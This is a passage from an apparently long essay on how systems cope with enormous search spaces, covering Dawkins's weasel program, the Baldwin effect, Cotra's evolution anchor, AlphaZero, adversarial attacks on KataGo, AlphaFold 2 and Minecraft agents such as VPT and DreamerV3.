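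The astronomer Fred Hoyle did not believe that life on Earth could have begun by chance. In a 1982 radio lecture, according to Korthof (1999), he imagined a whirlwind blowing through a junkyard that contained all the parts of a Boeing 747, and asked how likely it was to leave behind an airliner ready to fly. Hoyle also considered the roughly 2,000 enzymes a cell needs, the proteins that drive its chemistry, and put the chance of getting them all in a random trial at one in 10^40,000.

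That is one chance in 10^20 for each enzyme, multiplied together 2,000 times. Multiplying is correct if all the enzymes have to appear in the same trial. But if a cell can keep the first useful enzyme while the search for the second continues, the trials are added, giving 2,000 × 10^20, or 2 × 10^23. Simon's two safes differ in the same way. Biologists call this cumulative selection. A helpful mutation spreads through the population, and later mutations build on it. The biologist John Maynard Smith, whom Korthof quotes, replied to Hoyle that no biologist imagines complex structures arising in a single step. Isaak (2004), in *Index to Creationist Claims*, adds that evolution gradually modifies existing structures rather than assembling separate parts.

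Cumulative selection only works on things that reproduce, however, and Hoyle was talking about the first cell. Korthof points out that many of Hoyle's critics overlooked this. The origin of the first reproducing thing needs its own explanation. That thing may have been far simpler than a cell with 2,000 enzymes, and if so, Hoyle's figure does not measure how unlikely it was. His comparison fails completely for eyes and wings, which arose long after reproduction began.

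### Dawkins's weasel

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated cumulative selection with a small computer program. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows 27^28, or about 10^40, strings of that length. A machine typing 10^18 random strings a second would need, on average, about 27,000 times the age of the universe to produce the target.

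Dawkins's program starts from a random string and makes copies of it, with occasional errors. It picks the copy that most resembles the target phrase and repeats the process from that copy. In the run that Dawkins printed, the target phrase appeared after 43 generations. At 100 copies per generation, that would be 4,300 trials.

A simplified version makes it easier to see why so few trials are enough. On each trial, the program puts a random character in a random position, and keeps the change unless the string now matches the target less well. When only one character is still wrong, the chance of fixing it is one in 28 × 27, so this takes 756 trials on average. When k characters are wrong, it takes 756/k trials to fix one of them. If all 28 are wrong at the start, the total is

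756 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ≈ 2,970 trials.

For a phrase twice as long, the total rises to about 7,000, while the number of possible strings rises from 10^40 to 10^80.

Dawkins warned that the program is misleading because it compares each string with a distant goal. Evolution has no goal, and genes spread only if they help with survival or reproduction now. He later described programs that avoided this flaw by breeding simulated spider webs and scoring them by the flies they caught.

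More important for the search-space argument, the score goes up with every correct character. The programmer built that feedback into the problem. If the score showed only whether the whole phrase was right, the program would do no better than random typing. How much evolution can achieve therefore depends on how often partial solutions in nature are useful.

### When a partial solution is worth nothing

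Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the worst case for trial and error. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and 20 genes determine which of them exist. Only one of the 2^20 combinations helps the organism reproduce. All the others are equally useless, including those with 19 correct connections.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation had 1,000 organisms in each generation, according to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024). If each gene is equally likely to be right or wrong, the right combination turns up about once in 1,050 generations. The population then soon loses it, because offspring mix the genes of two parents and almost any mate breaks up the combination. The simulation never solved the problem in this form.

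They then let the organisms learn. A gene could now take three forms: 1 made the connection, 0 left it out, and ? installed a switch that the organism could set during its life. The useful network had all 20 connections, so 0 was always wrong. According to Houghton, each gene started as ? with probability one half, and as 1 or 0 with probability one quarter each. An organism tried random switch settings up to 1,000 times, stopping if it found the useful network. The sooner it succeeded, the more likely it was to become a parent. Its offspring inherited the ? genes but not the settings it had learned.

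At the start, about three organisms in 1,000 have no wrong gene, since 0.75^20 is 0.0032. Such an organism has about 13 switches on average, and roughly one chance in six of finding the right setting in its lifetime. The population therefore has about one success every two generations, which is enough for selection to begin. From then on, each switch replaced by a correct gene halves the average search time, and so brings more offspring. An organism with no wrong genes needs 1,024 tries on average if it has ten switches, 512 if it has nine, and 256 if it has eight.

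After about 20 generations, the wrong versions of the genes had disappeared. About 55% of the genes were correct and 45% were still switches, and according to Houghton these proportions then stayed the same. Evolution had fixed about half of the network, and each organism had to learn the rest anew.

Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Trying a switch setting takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism, and Hinton and Nowlan argued that it can help the search almost as much. Learning did not reduce the total number of trials, though. The 20,000 organisms in twenty generations could make up to 20 million learning tries between them, about 20 for every possible combination. Hinton and Nowlan added in a footnote that the organism must already be able to recognise the useful network when it finds it. It therefore needs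 something like a built-in verifier before learning can help.

Cooperation can also give partial solutions some value. Houghton removed learning from the model and put 1,024 organisms into groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has the correct form. The average number of correct genes per organism rose quickly from six to 16, then slowly approached 20. Without the groups, the population never found the solution. Houghton presents this as a demonstration rather than a proof because the model is extremely simplified.

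Hinton and Nowlan did not settle whether the spaces that evolution searches have gentle slopes even without learning. If they do, the Baldwin effect matters little; otherwise, learning may be one of the main reasons evolution could cross them. Evolution's success is good evidence that the slopes exist, but, as Hinton and Nowlan noted, it doesn't show that they would exist without learning.

### Thirty thousand generations for a new food

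An experiment with bacteria illustrates how long a useful change can take to evolve. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* in separate flasks. Besides the sugar they eat, the liquid contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Any cell that could use it would have a large supply to itself.

Cells in one of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years, or more than 30,000 generations (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). That many human generations would take about 750,000 years. After 30 years, the other eleven populations still could not use citrate.

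The first cells that could use citrate appeared only after a long wait, and they used it poorly. Later mutations improved the ability through ordinary hill climbing, because each improvement brought more food. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* cites Lenski's experiment as a well-characterised case of historical contingency, in which a mutation is useful only to cells that already carry certain others. Leon and colleagues found that citrate use also depended on the population keeping its potential to adapt until competition subsided. One success in twelve populations is too few to estimate how long such a step usually takes, but it shows that selection can miss a large reward for tens of thousands of generations if the first step towards it brings none of that reward.

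### What the trials cost

Yudkowsky replied that the objection from evolution does not account for how much time and material evolution used. In *Optimization*, he called evolution stupid by human standards, though he granted that nobody could yet build a butterfly. Human engineers use vastly less time and material than a global ecosystem of millions of species, and he thought they were catching up fast.

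Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought human designs were generally worse than nature's but improving, as she explained in Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Eyes, she said, have more megapixels than cameras, if one translates sharpness of vision into pixels, and they are smaller and take less energy to make. But a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a hundred years, while evolution had billions of years. Solar panels convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, although they cost far more to produce.

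These examples are hand-picked. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts described a plan, in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, to compare the two systematically on 32 problems, from flying to pumping blood, but it had no results yet. Still, the difference in time is so large that a few unfavourable cases would hardly change the conclusion that engineers reach designs of roughly comparable quality with far fewer trials.

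Engineers can do this because they know a great deal before they start, which supports step 3. It supports step 4 less strongly, because much of that knowledge is accumulated science. They also use evolution's method when a simulator can run trials quickly, for example to design antennas.

Yudkowsky's comparison also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to produce a brain that can learn, which the engineers already have when they start. Should an AI developer expect to repeat that process?

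### The evolution anchor

Cotra tried to estimate it in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She wanted to know when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She made six estimates of the computation needed, each based on a comparison with biology. One of them, the evolution anchor, was the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared.

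Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises the assumptions. The average ancestor performed about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, and about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. The report put a nematode at 10,000 arithmetic operations a second, and the time since the first neurons at roughly 10^16 seconds, or several hundred million years. Multiplying these gives

10^21 animals × 10^4 operations a second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations.

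Cotra compared this with a single human life. She told Filan that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which comes to 10^24 over 30 years. If both figures are roughly right, growing up uses one part in 10^17 of the computation that evolution used to produce a child's way of learning.

The anchor was meant as a cautious estimate. It assumes that developers would have to repeat evolution's whole search for a good learning method, and would search no more efficiently. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%, and reserved another 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. It still influenced the debate, because it seemed to set an upper limit on how long AI could take to develop. The blog Cold Takes argued that if the report's trends continued, even computation on this scale would probably become affordable this century.

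The evolutionary anchor was always a rough upper bound. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere objected that it counts only the animals' neurons. What neurons do depends on what the animal sees and touches, so repeating evolution would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in. A commenter replied that this might add little, because increasing the total computation by less than half would provide about 10^12 operations a second for every 10-by-10-metre plot on Earth, about what a high-end graphics card can do. Sempere wasn't convinced that a world could be divided up so neatly, and neither of them could say how detailed it would have to be.

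Another commenter suggested that evolution on Earth may have been unusually quick. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how long it took, so Earth may not be typical, and a second attempt could take much longer. On the other side, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, converts the energy Earth has received from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body. This gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 operations, a fifth of Cotra's figure. The paper is an unpolished draft, but it used quite different inputs and reached a figure close to hers.

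Developers have so far needed far less computation than this. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have reached about 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, a hundred trillion times less than the evolution anchor. Yet AI models can already do software work that would take a skilled person a day.

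One reason is that developers trained their models on text that people had written, so the models could learn from the results of human thought without repeating the search that produced human brains. Transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast, has not arrived, so nobody knows exactly how much computation it takes. But the evolution anchor now looks far too high as an estimate, though it may still be useful as an upper bound.

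Cotra's overall forecast was also too slow. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, which Astral Codex Ten considers no longer plausible. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Yudkowsky had distrusted the anchors from the start and expected some new approach to make them irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten sees no such change so far, only larger computers and steadily better algorithms. The improvement in algorithms is still good evidence for his point about how much computation is needed, because people achieved it in years rather than geological ages.

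### Which steps survive

Evolution is consistent with step 1 because it did not rely on brute force. Step 2 also holds, although selection exploited the structure of its search space without representing or understanding it. Selection needed only that small changes to a working organism often leave it working and sometimes improve it.

Step 3 is true only under certain conditions. Trial and error can produce designs as complex as an eye without any knowledge from other tasks, provided that small improvements bring a benefit along the way and the number of trials is vast. Carmakers can't build that many prototypes.

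Evolution also makes step 4 harder to state. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky said that natural selection and human intelligence can both optimise across many domains, unlike the narrow AI of 2008. If natural selection counts as general, a general method can be extremely simple and still be slow. The argument requires a method that is general and needs few trials, and the human mind is the only strong candidate among the products of evolution.

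## Go and protein folding: enormous search spaces mastered by specialised systems

Go and protein folding had long been standard examples of search spaces too large for brute force. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test almost as accurately as experiments could measure them. Neither system could do much else, so they are difficult cases for the claim that very complex tasks require a general core capability. In 2021 Ngo treated such cases as a trend that forecasters could extend.

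### The number of positions in chess and Go

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each side then gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10^120 possible games. A machine that calculated a million games a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but it would need about 10^43 entries. He concluded that a chess program should aim for skilful play because perfect play was impractical.

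John Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44* bases its more recent estimate on a sample of two million positions, each checked for legality. A Go board has 361 points, each of which is empty or holds a black or white stone. This allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172, according to MathWorld. A position is legal only if every group of connected stones touches an empty point. Tromp determined the exact number of legal positions, about 2.08 × 10^170, in January 2016. A forum post, *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (2016), quotes the number in full.

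Chess and Go both have search spaces far larger than the 4 × 10^35 trials that the imaginary machine could make in the age of the universe. Yet a computer beat the world chess champion almost 19 years before one beat a Go player of similar rank. It was much easier for people to write down what makes a position good in chess than in Go. Size alone doesn't explain the delay, because brute force is infeasible in both games.

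### Deep Blue

Shannon proposed that a chess program should look a few moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is. His sample formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. When looking ahead, the program selects the move with the highest estimate on its own turns and the move with the lowest on its opponent's turns.

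Later chess programs avoided most of this work by using a technique called alpha-beta search. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then discovers that a second move would let the opponent capture the program's queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without checking any other replies, because one good reply is enough to rule it out. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 656 billion sequences of four moves by each side. A program that always looked at the best move first would need to evaluate only about 1.6 million of the final positions, and it would reach the same decision.

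Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, used this method to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games in May 1997. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, attributes the machine's skill to brute force computing power and reports that it could evaluate 200 million positions a second. At that rate it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, a negligible share of the 10^44 legal ones, so its search was not brute force in the strict sense. It depended on looking at the right positions and judging them well. The designers' slides for the Hot Chips conference describe 30 connected computers with 16 special chess chips each. The designers set out to build every evaluation rule from chess books into the chips, and added rules for every known weakness of computer players. Deep Blue's prior knowledge came from people, who entered it by hand.

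### How AlphaGo Zero searches

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics for it, and programs had to learn them instead.

DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks. A policy network gave the probability of playing each move, and a value network estimated who would win. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

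Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a board position and returns both the move probabilities and a value between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The network guides a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which works as follows:

- Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions that the search has already reached through that move. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
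- When the program reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it.
- The program includes this value in the averages for all the moves that led there, and starts again from the current position.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. Leaving out the scaling factor, and counting the average value of an untried move as zero, their sums are 0.6 and 0.1, so the search tries A first. If the network then values the resulting position at −0.3, A's sum falls to 0.6/2 − 0.3 = 0, and the search turns to B. The search mostly explores moves that look promising, but it can switch to others after bad results. During training, the program ran 1,600 such simulations before each move, taking about 0.4 seconds in total, and favoured the moves the search had tried most often.

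The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose on its own, so training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search results. Training also brings its predictions of the winner closer to the actual game results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero started with random play and, in three days, played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. If a game lasts 200 moves, those three days involved about 1.6 trillion simulations, or one for every 10^158 legal positions. The program could play well only because what it learned from the positions it had seen also applied to new ones, as step 2 requires.

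Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days and measured how much the search added. On the Elo scale they used, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network scored 3,055 by playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. The version that beat Fan Hui scored 3,144, so the network alone had most of a champion's skill. With search, the program scored 5,185. If the scale holds over a gap this wide, the network alone would win fewer than one in 100,000 games against the full program.

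Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught program overtook and beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred some that were new to them. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although these long chases across the board are among the first things human beginners learn.

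### One algorithm, three separate networks

In December 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same algorithm to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It called the result AlphaZero (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero played 100-game matches against Stockfish, which had won a computer chess championship, Elmo, which had won a computer shogi championship, and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

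| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 40,000 | – |
| Opponent's positions per second | 70 million | 35 million | – |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

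Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero but did not win a game against it. Stockfish used alpha-beta search with evaluation rules that experts had refined over decades. AlphaZero's network captured more of the structure of chess, so it was much better at selecting the positions worth examining and needed far fewer trials during play.

But training took an enormous number of trials. The short training times were possible only because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games, about 1,400 a second in chess. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 60 years would complete 219,000, and AlphaZero played 200 times as many. A system that had to learn chess from as few games as a person does would need another source of knowledge.

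*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. But only the algorithm was general. It worked for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random settings each time. Nothing learned in chess helped with shogi, although the two games have much in common.

The algorithm also had the exact rules, which it used to simulate moves and determine who had won. These rules gave it a perfect simulator and a perfect verifier, so it could learn everything else from trials on the task itself.

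Self-play has another advantage that most tasks lack. Two equally weak players still produce a winner and a loser, so even random play gives the network something to learn from. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) studied Sokoban, a puzzle that has no opponent and in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A hard puzzle can take hundreds of steps, and random play will never solve it, so the program gets no reward. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had the same difficulty when 19 correct connections were worth no more than none.

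Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by making easier versions of each puzzle. They kept only two boxes and two marked squares, trained an AlphaZero-style program on these cases, and then gradually added boxes until the puzzle was complete. Within a day of training, the program solved hard puzzles that specialised Sokoban solvers could not solve in any reasonable time. Each network trained on only one puzzle and its easier versions, and it became worse at the easier versions as it learned harder ones. The experiment extends the method beyond games with opponents, but only to a task that people can make easier and a computer can simulate exactly.

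### The attacks on KataGo

AlphaZero-style training produces superhuman Go players, but what they learn has surprising gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a new attacker.

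This attacker found a different weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, slowly surrounds the group, and captures it. KataGo does not react until too late. The attack won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Both attackers play Go so badly that amateurs easily beat them, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the main weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

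The likely explanation is that strong players rarely build such rings, so self-play gave KataGo little experience of them. Its network had learned patterns that work in games between good players. An amateur who understands that surrounded stones die can apply this to a ring of any size. KataGo's knowledge was narrow even within Go, and its search could not make up for this.

But the attacks don't show that a more general system would be free of such gaps. Wang and colleagues needed almost 14% as much computation as KataGo's training to find the second gap, and nobody has searched human players for weaknesses as thoroughly. KataGo also remains far stronger than any person who plays in the ordinary way, so a system can master a search space for nearly all practical purposes and still fail badly in some parts of it.

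### Levinthal's paradox

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. A chain of 100 amino acids has 99 links, with two angles of rotation at each. If each of these 198 angles can take three values, the chain has 3^198 possible shapes, or about 3 × 10^94. Trying them all at 10^13 a second would take about 10^74 years. Yet measured folding times run from microseconds to hours, according to the review *Life in Phases*.

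This puzzle is named after the biologist Cyrus Levinthal, whose 1969 paper *How to Fold Graciously* estimated that a protein with 150 amino acids has 10^300 possible configurations. The protein could try at most 10^8 of them in the few seconds it takes to fold. Levinthal proposed that nearby amino acids quickly form stable local structures that guide the rest of the folding, so the protein does not search at random.

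Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, calculated how strong such guidance must be. In their model, each of N links is either correct or wrong, with two ways of being wrong for each way of being correct. A wrong link costs extra energy U. Links change at random, but those that are wrong change more readily than those that are correct. For a long chain, the average time until every link is correct is approximately

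T = (1 + K)^N / (N k₀), with K = 2e^(−U/kT)

where k₀ is the rate at which a correct link goes wrong, and kT is a measure of the energy of random thermal motion. Zwanzig and colleagues used 100 links and assumed that a wrong link corrects itself a billion times a second. The formula then gives these results:

| Energy cost of a wrong link | Links correct at a typical moment | Average folding time |
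|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8 × 10^28 years |
| 1 kT | 58% | about 400,000 years |
| 2 kT | 79% | about 1 second |
| 3 kT | 91% | about 1.3 microseconds |

The number of possible shapes is the same in every row, about 5 × 10^47, but a small preference for the correct state at each of 100 links reduces the time by dozens of orders of magnitude. Zwanzig and colleagues compared this with Dawkins's weasel program, which scores each letter separately. Their model is limited by a similar assumption, that each wrong link adds its own energy penalty. They did not expect the model to be directly useful as a theory of real folding.

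Later work, however, supported the general idea. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, reported that simulations and theory had replaced the picture of a random search with one in which energy favours movement towards the final shape over much of the huge search space. A protein can then reach this shape by many routes and doesn't need one special pathway.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape

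That slope helps the protein fold, but scientists still have to calculate the shape if they want to predict it. Simulating the physics takes too much computation even for moderately large proteins, and accurate models of the forces are hard to build. Measuring a single structure in the laboratory can take months or years.

Since 1994 researchers have tested prediction methods in a blind competition called CASP. The organisers give them the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still measuring, and independent assessors later compare the predictions with the measured structures. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow progress until 2016, when difficult proteins were still out of reach, followed by large improvements in 2018 and 2020.

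AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's entry in 2020, uses the results of two other kinds of search. One is evolution. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and all of them had to keep working. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may be harmful unless the other changes too. Positions that tend to change together are therefore likely to be close to each other. The other is laboratory work, which had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain how the system combines the two:

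1. It searches databases for sequences related to the new protein and lines them up. One of these databases covers 2.2 billion sequences. It also looks for a few known structures of similar proteins to use as templates.
2. A neural network builds two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The network has 48 blocks, and each passes information between the tables. It updates the pairs in triangles, because the distances have to fit together. If A is close to B and B is close to C, for example, A can't be far from C.
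3. A second part of the network treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into position. It may temporarily break the links of the chain, so that every part can move at once.
4. The system feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it, and estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is.

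Jumper and colleagues extracted the network's predicted structure after every block, which gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. The predictions improved steadily for most of the way. With a very difficult protein from the coronavirus, the network rearranged parts of the structure through many blocks before it reached a good one. In both cases it produced at most a few hundred structures, out of the 10^94 or more that are possible by Levinthal's reasoning.

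Jumper and colleagues trained a network on the protein structures published by the end of April 2018. They used it to predict the structures of about 356,000 further sequences, then trained a new network on a mixture of the highest-confidence predictions and the measured structures. They also trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the aligned sequences. Training took about 11 days.

In the 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* cites the organisers' summed scores, which were 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up. Outside the competition, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains without a close match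 in the training data.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy depends heavily on how many evolutionarily related sequences the databases contain for a protein. Accuracy falls substantially with fewer than about 30, while sequences beyond about 100 add little. AlphaFold 2 is also much less accurate on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins. These limits suggest that it learned to interpret a particular kind of evidence very well, rather than to work out folding from basic physics.

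AlphaFold soon became a standard tool. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) applied it to almost all human proteins. Experiments had determined the structure of only 17% of the amino acids in these proteins. Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2026 the review *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling* still recommended AlphaFold as a convenient alternative to slow experiments and to simulations that rely on random sampling.

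### Why neither system needed a general core capability

Go and protein folding confirm steps 1 and 2 of the argument, because nobody solved either problem by enumeration and both systems succeeded by exploiting structure. The two cases differ on step 3. AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as its hardware allowed, and the rules scored each one perfectly, so trials on the task itself revealed all the structure it needed. AlphaFold 2 makes no trials on a new protein. Its knowledge comes entirely from other proteins, consistent with step 3's claim about what must happen when trials are scarce. But predicting the structures of those proteins is nearly the same task, so a specialised system could carry the knowledge over, contrary to step 4.

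However, the data took a great deal of work to collect. If each of the 100,000 known structures had taken only six months to determine by experiment, the total would be 50,000 years of work. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold was built on decades of such experiments and on the gradual development of statistical methods. A field without a comparable archive can't copy the approach just by training a larger network.

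A defender of step 4 could reply that general ability was still necessary, because the people who designed these systems had it. Jumper and colleagues borrowed from distant fields. The exercise of filling in hidden parts of a sequence came from language models, and training on the network's own confident predictions resembles a method from image recognition. The engineers, rather than the systems, transferred this knowledge between very different tasks. This reply supports step 4 as a claim about the whole process of invention, including the human designers, but it doesn't support the forecast that specialised systems will stall on complex tasks, because the finished systems reached the highest level in their fields without general ability of their own.

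We can be less sure how far this success extends to other tasks, because researchers did not choose these two at random. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and protein prediction had a large public archive and a regular blind test. These conditions attract researchers and also make a specialised system more likely to succeed. The two cases show that a task can have a huge search space without requiring a general core capability, but we can't infer from them how many other complex tasks offer equally good data or simulators.

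## Minecraft: the same task learned with and without prior knowledge

Random play gives a Go program something to learn from, but in the video game Minecraft it achieves almost nothing. Players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, which they dig up and turn into tools. Obtaining a diamond became a standard challenge for AI, and researchers have trained systems to do it both with and without human knowledge.

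### From a tree to a diamond

The player starts with empty hands and needs each tool to get the materials for the next. Hitting a tree yields logs, which the player turns into planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and the stone pickaxe can mine iron ore. The furnace turns the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to get one, which is about 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

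*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) points out that a player acting at random has practically no chance of getting even the first log. A player who already faces a tree must hold down the attack button for three seconds, or 60 consecutive actions. If the button is equally likely to be up or down at each action, the chance of this is (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18. At 20 actions a second, getting one log would take about 3.7 billion years on average.

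In a ten-minute game, the chance of getting a single log by acting at random is about one in 200 trillion. Making everything up to a diamond pickaxe takes about five logs, and the chance of getting five in one game is below one in 10^73. The odds of getting a diamond are clearly hopeless, though nobody can state them exactly because there are shortcuts, such as finding iron in a village chest.

### Learning from videos of people

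Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had their system learn from people first. The internet has a vast number of Minecraft videos, but these do not record which keys the players pressed. VPT works around this in four stages:

1. Baker and colleagues paid people to play and recorded their keys and mouse movements. With 1,962 hours of these recordings, they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each moment of a video. It can use the frames after the action as well as those before. If the inventory suddenly appears on the screen, for example, the player has probably just pressed the E key. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy.
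2. The model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the actions it inferred.
3. A second network learned to imitate the players by predicting each action from the earlier frames alone. It then trained further on videos of people starting new worlds.
4. The imitator practised in the game itself through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

After training only to imitate the 70,000 hours, the network made about one crafting table in every five hours of play, while the paid players made more than five an hour. But this was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Over six days, the agent played about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or almost 27 years of play. By the end, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, compared with 57% for people given the same goal. It found diamonds in almost 20% of games, compared with 15% for people,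 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12%.

Baker and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning on a network that started with random weights. It earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. A network that had imitated the 70,000 hours of video but had no extra training on new worlds learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but never smelted an ingot.

Imitating the videos also taught the agent skills it could only use later, such as smelting iron. To preserve these skills, Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for behaving too differently from the imitator. Without the penalty, it never got past the crafting table, probably because it forgot how to make pickaxes while practising with wood.

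### Learning without any human play

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, obtained diamonds without using any human play. Nature later published this work as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Their system, DreamerV3, learns a simulator of the game while it plays and trains its behaviour inside that simulator. It consists of three neural networks:

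- The world model compresses the screen image, the inventory and the player's health into a compact description of the situation. From this description and an action, it predicts the next situation, the reward and whether the game continues.
- The critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a situation.
- The actor chooses the actions.

As the agent plays, the world model trains on the agent's stored experience. From moments in that experience, the model predicts about 15 steps ahead, with the actor choosing the actions. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to rewards or to situations the critic scores highly. Fifteen steps last less than a second in the game, so any longer plan depends on the critic's scores.

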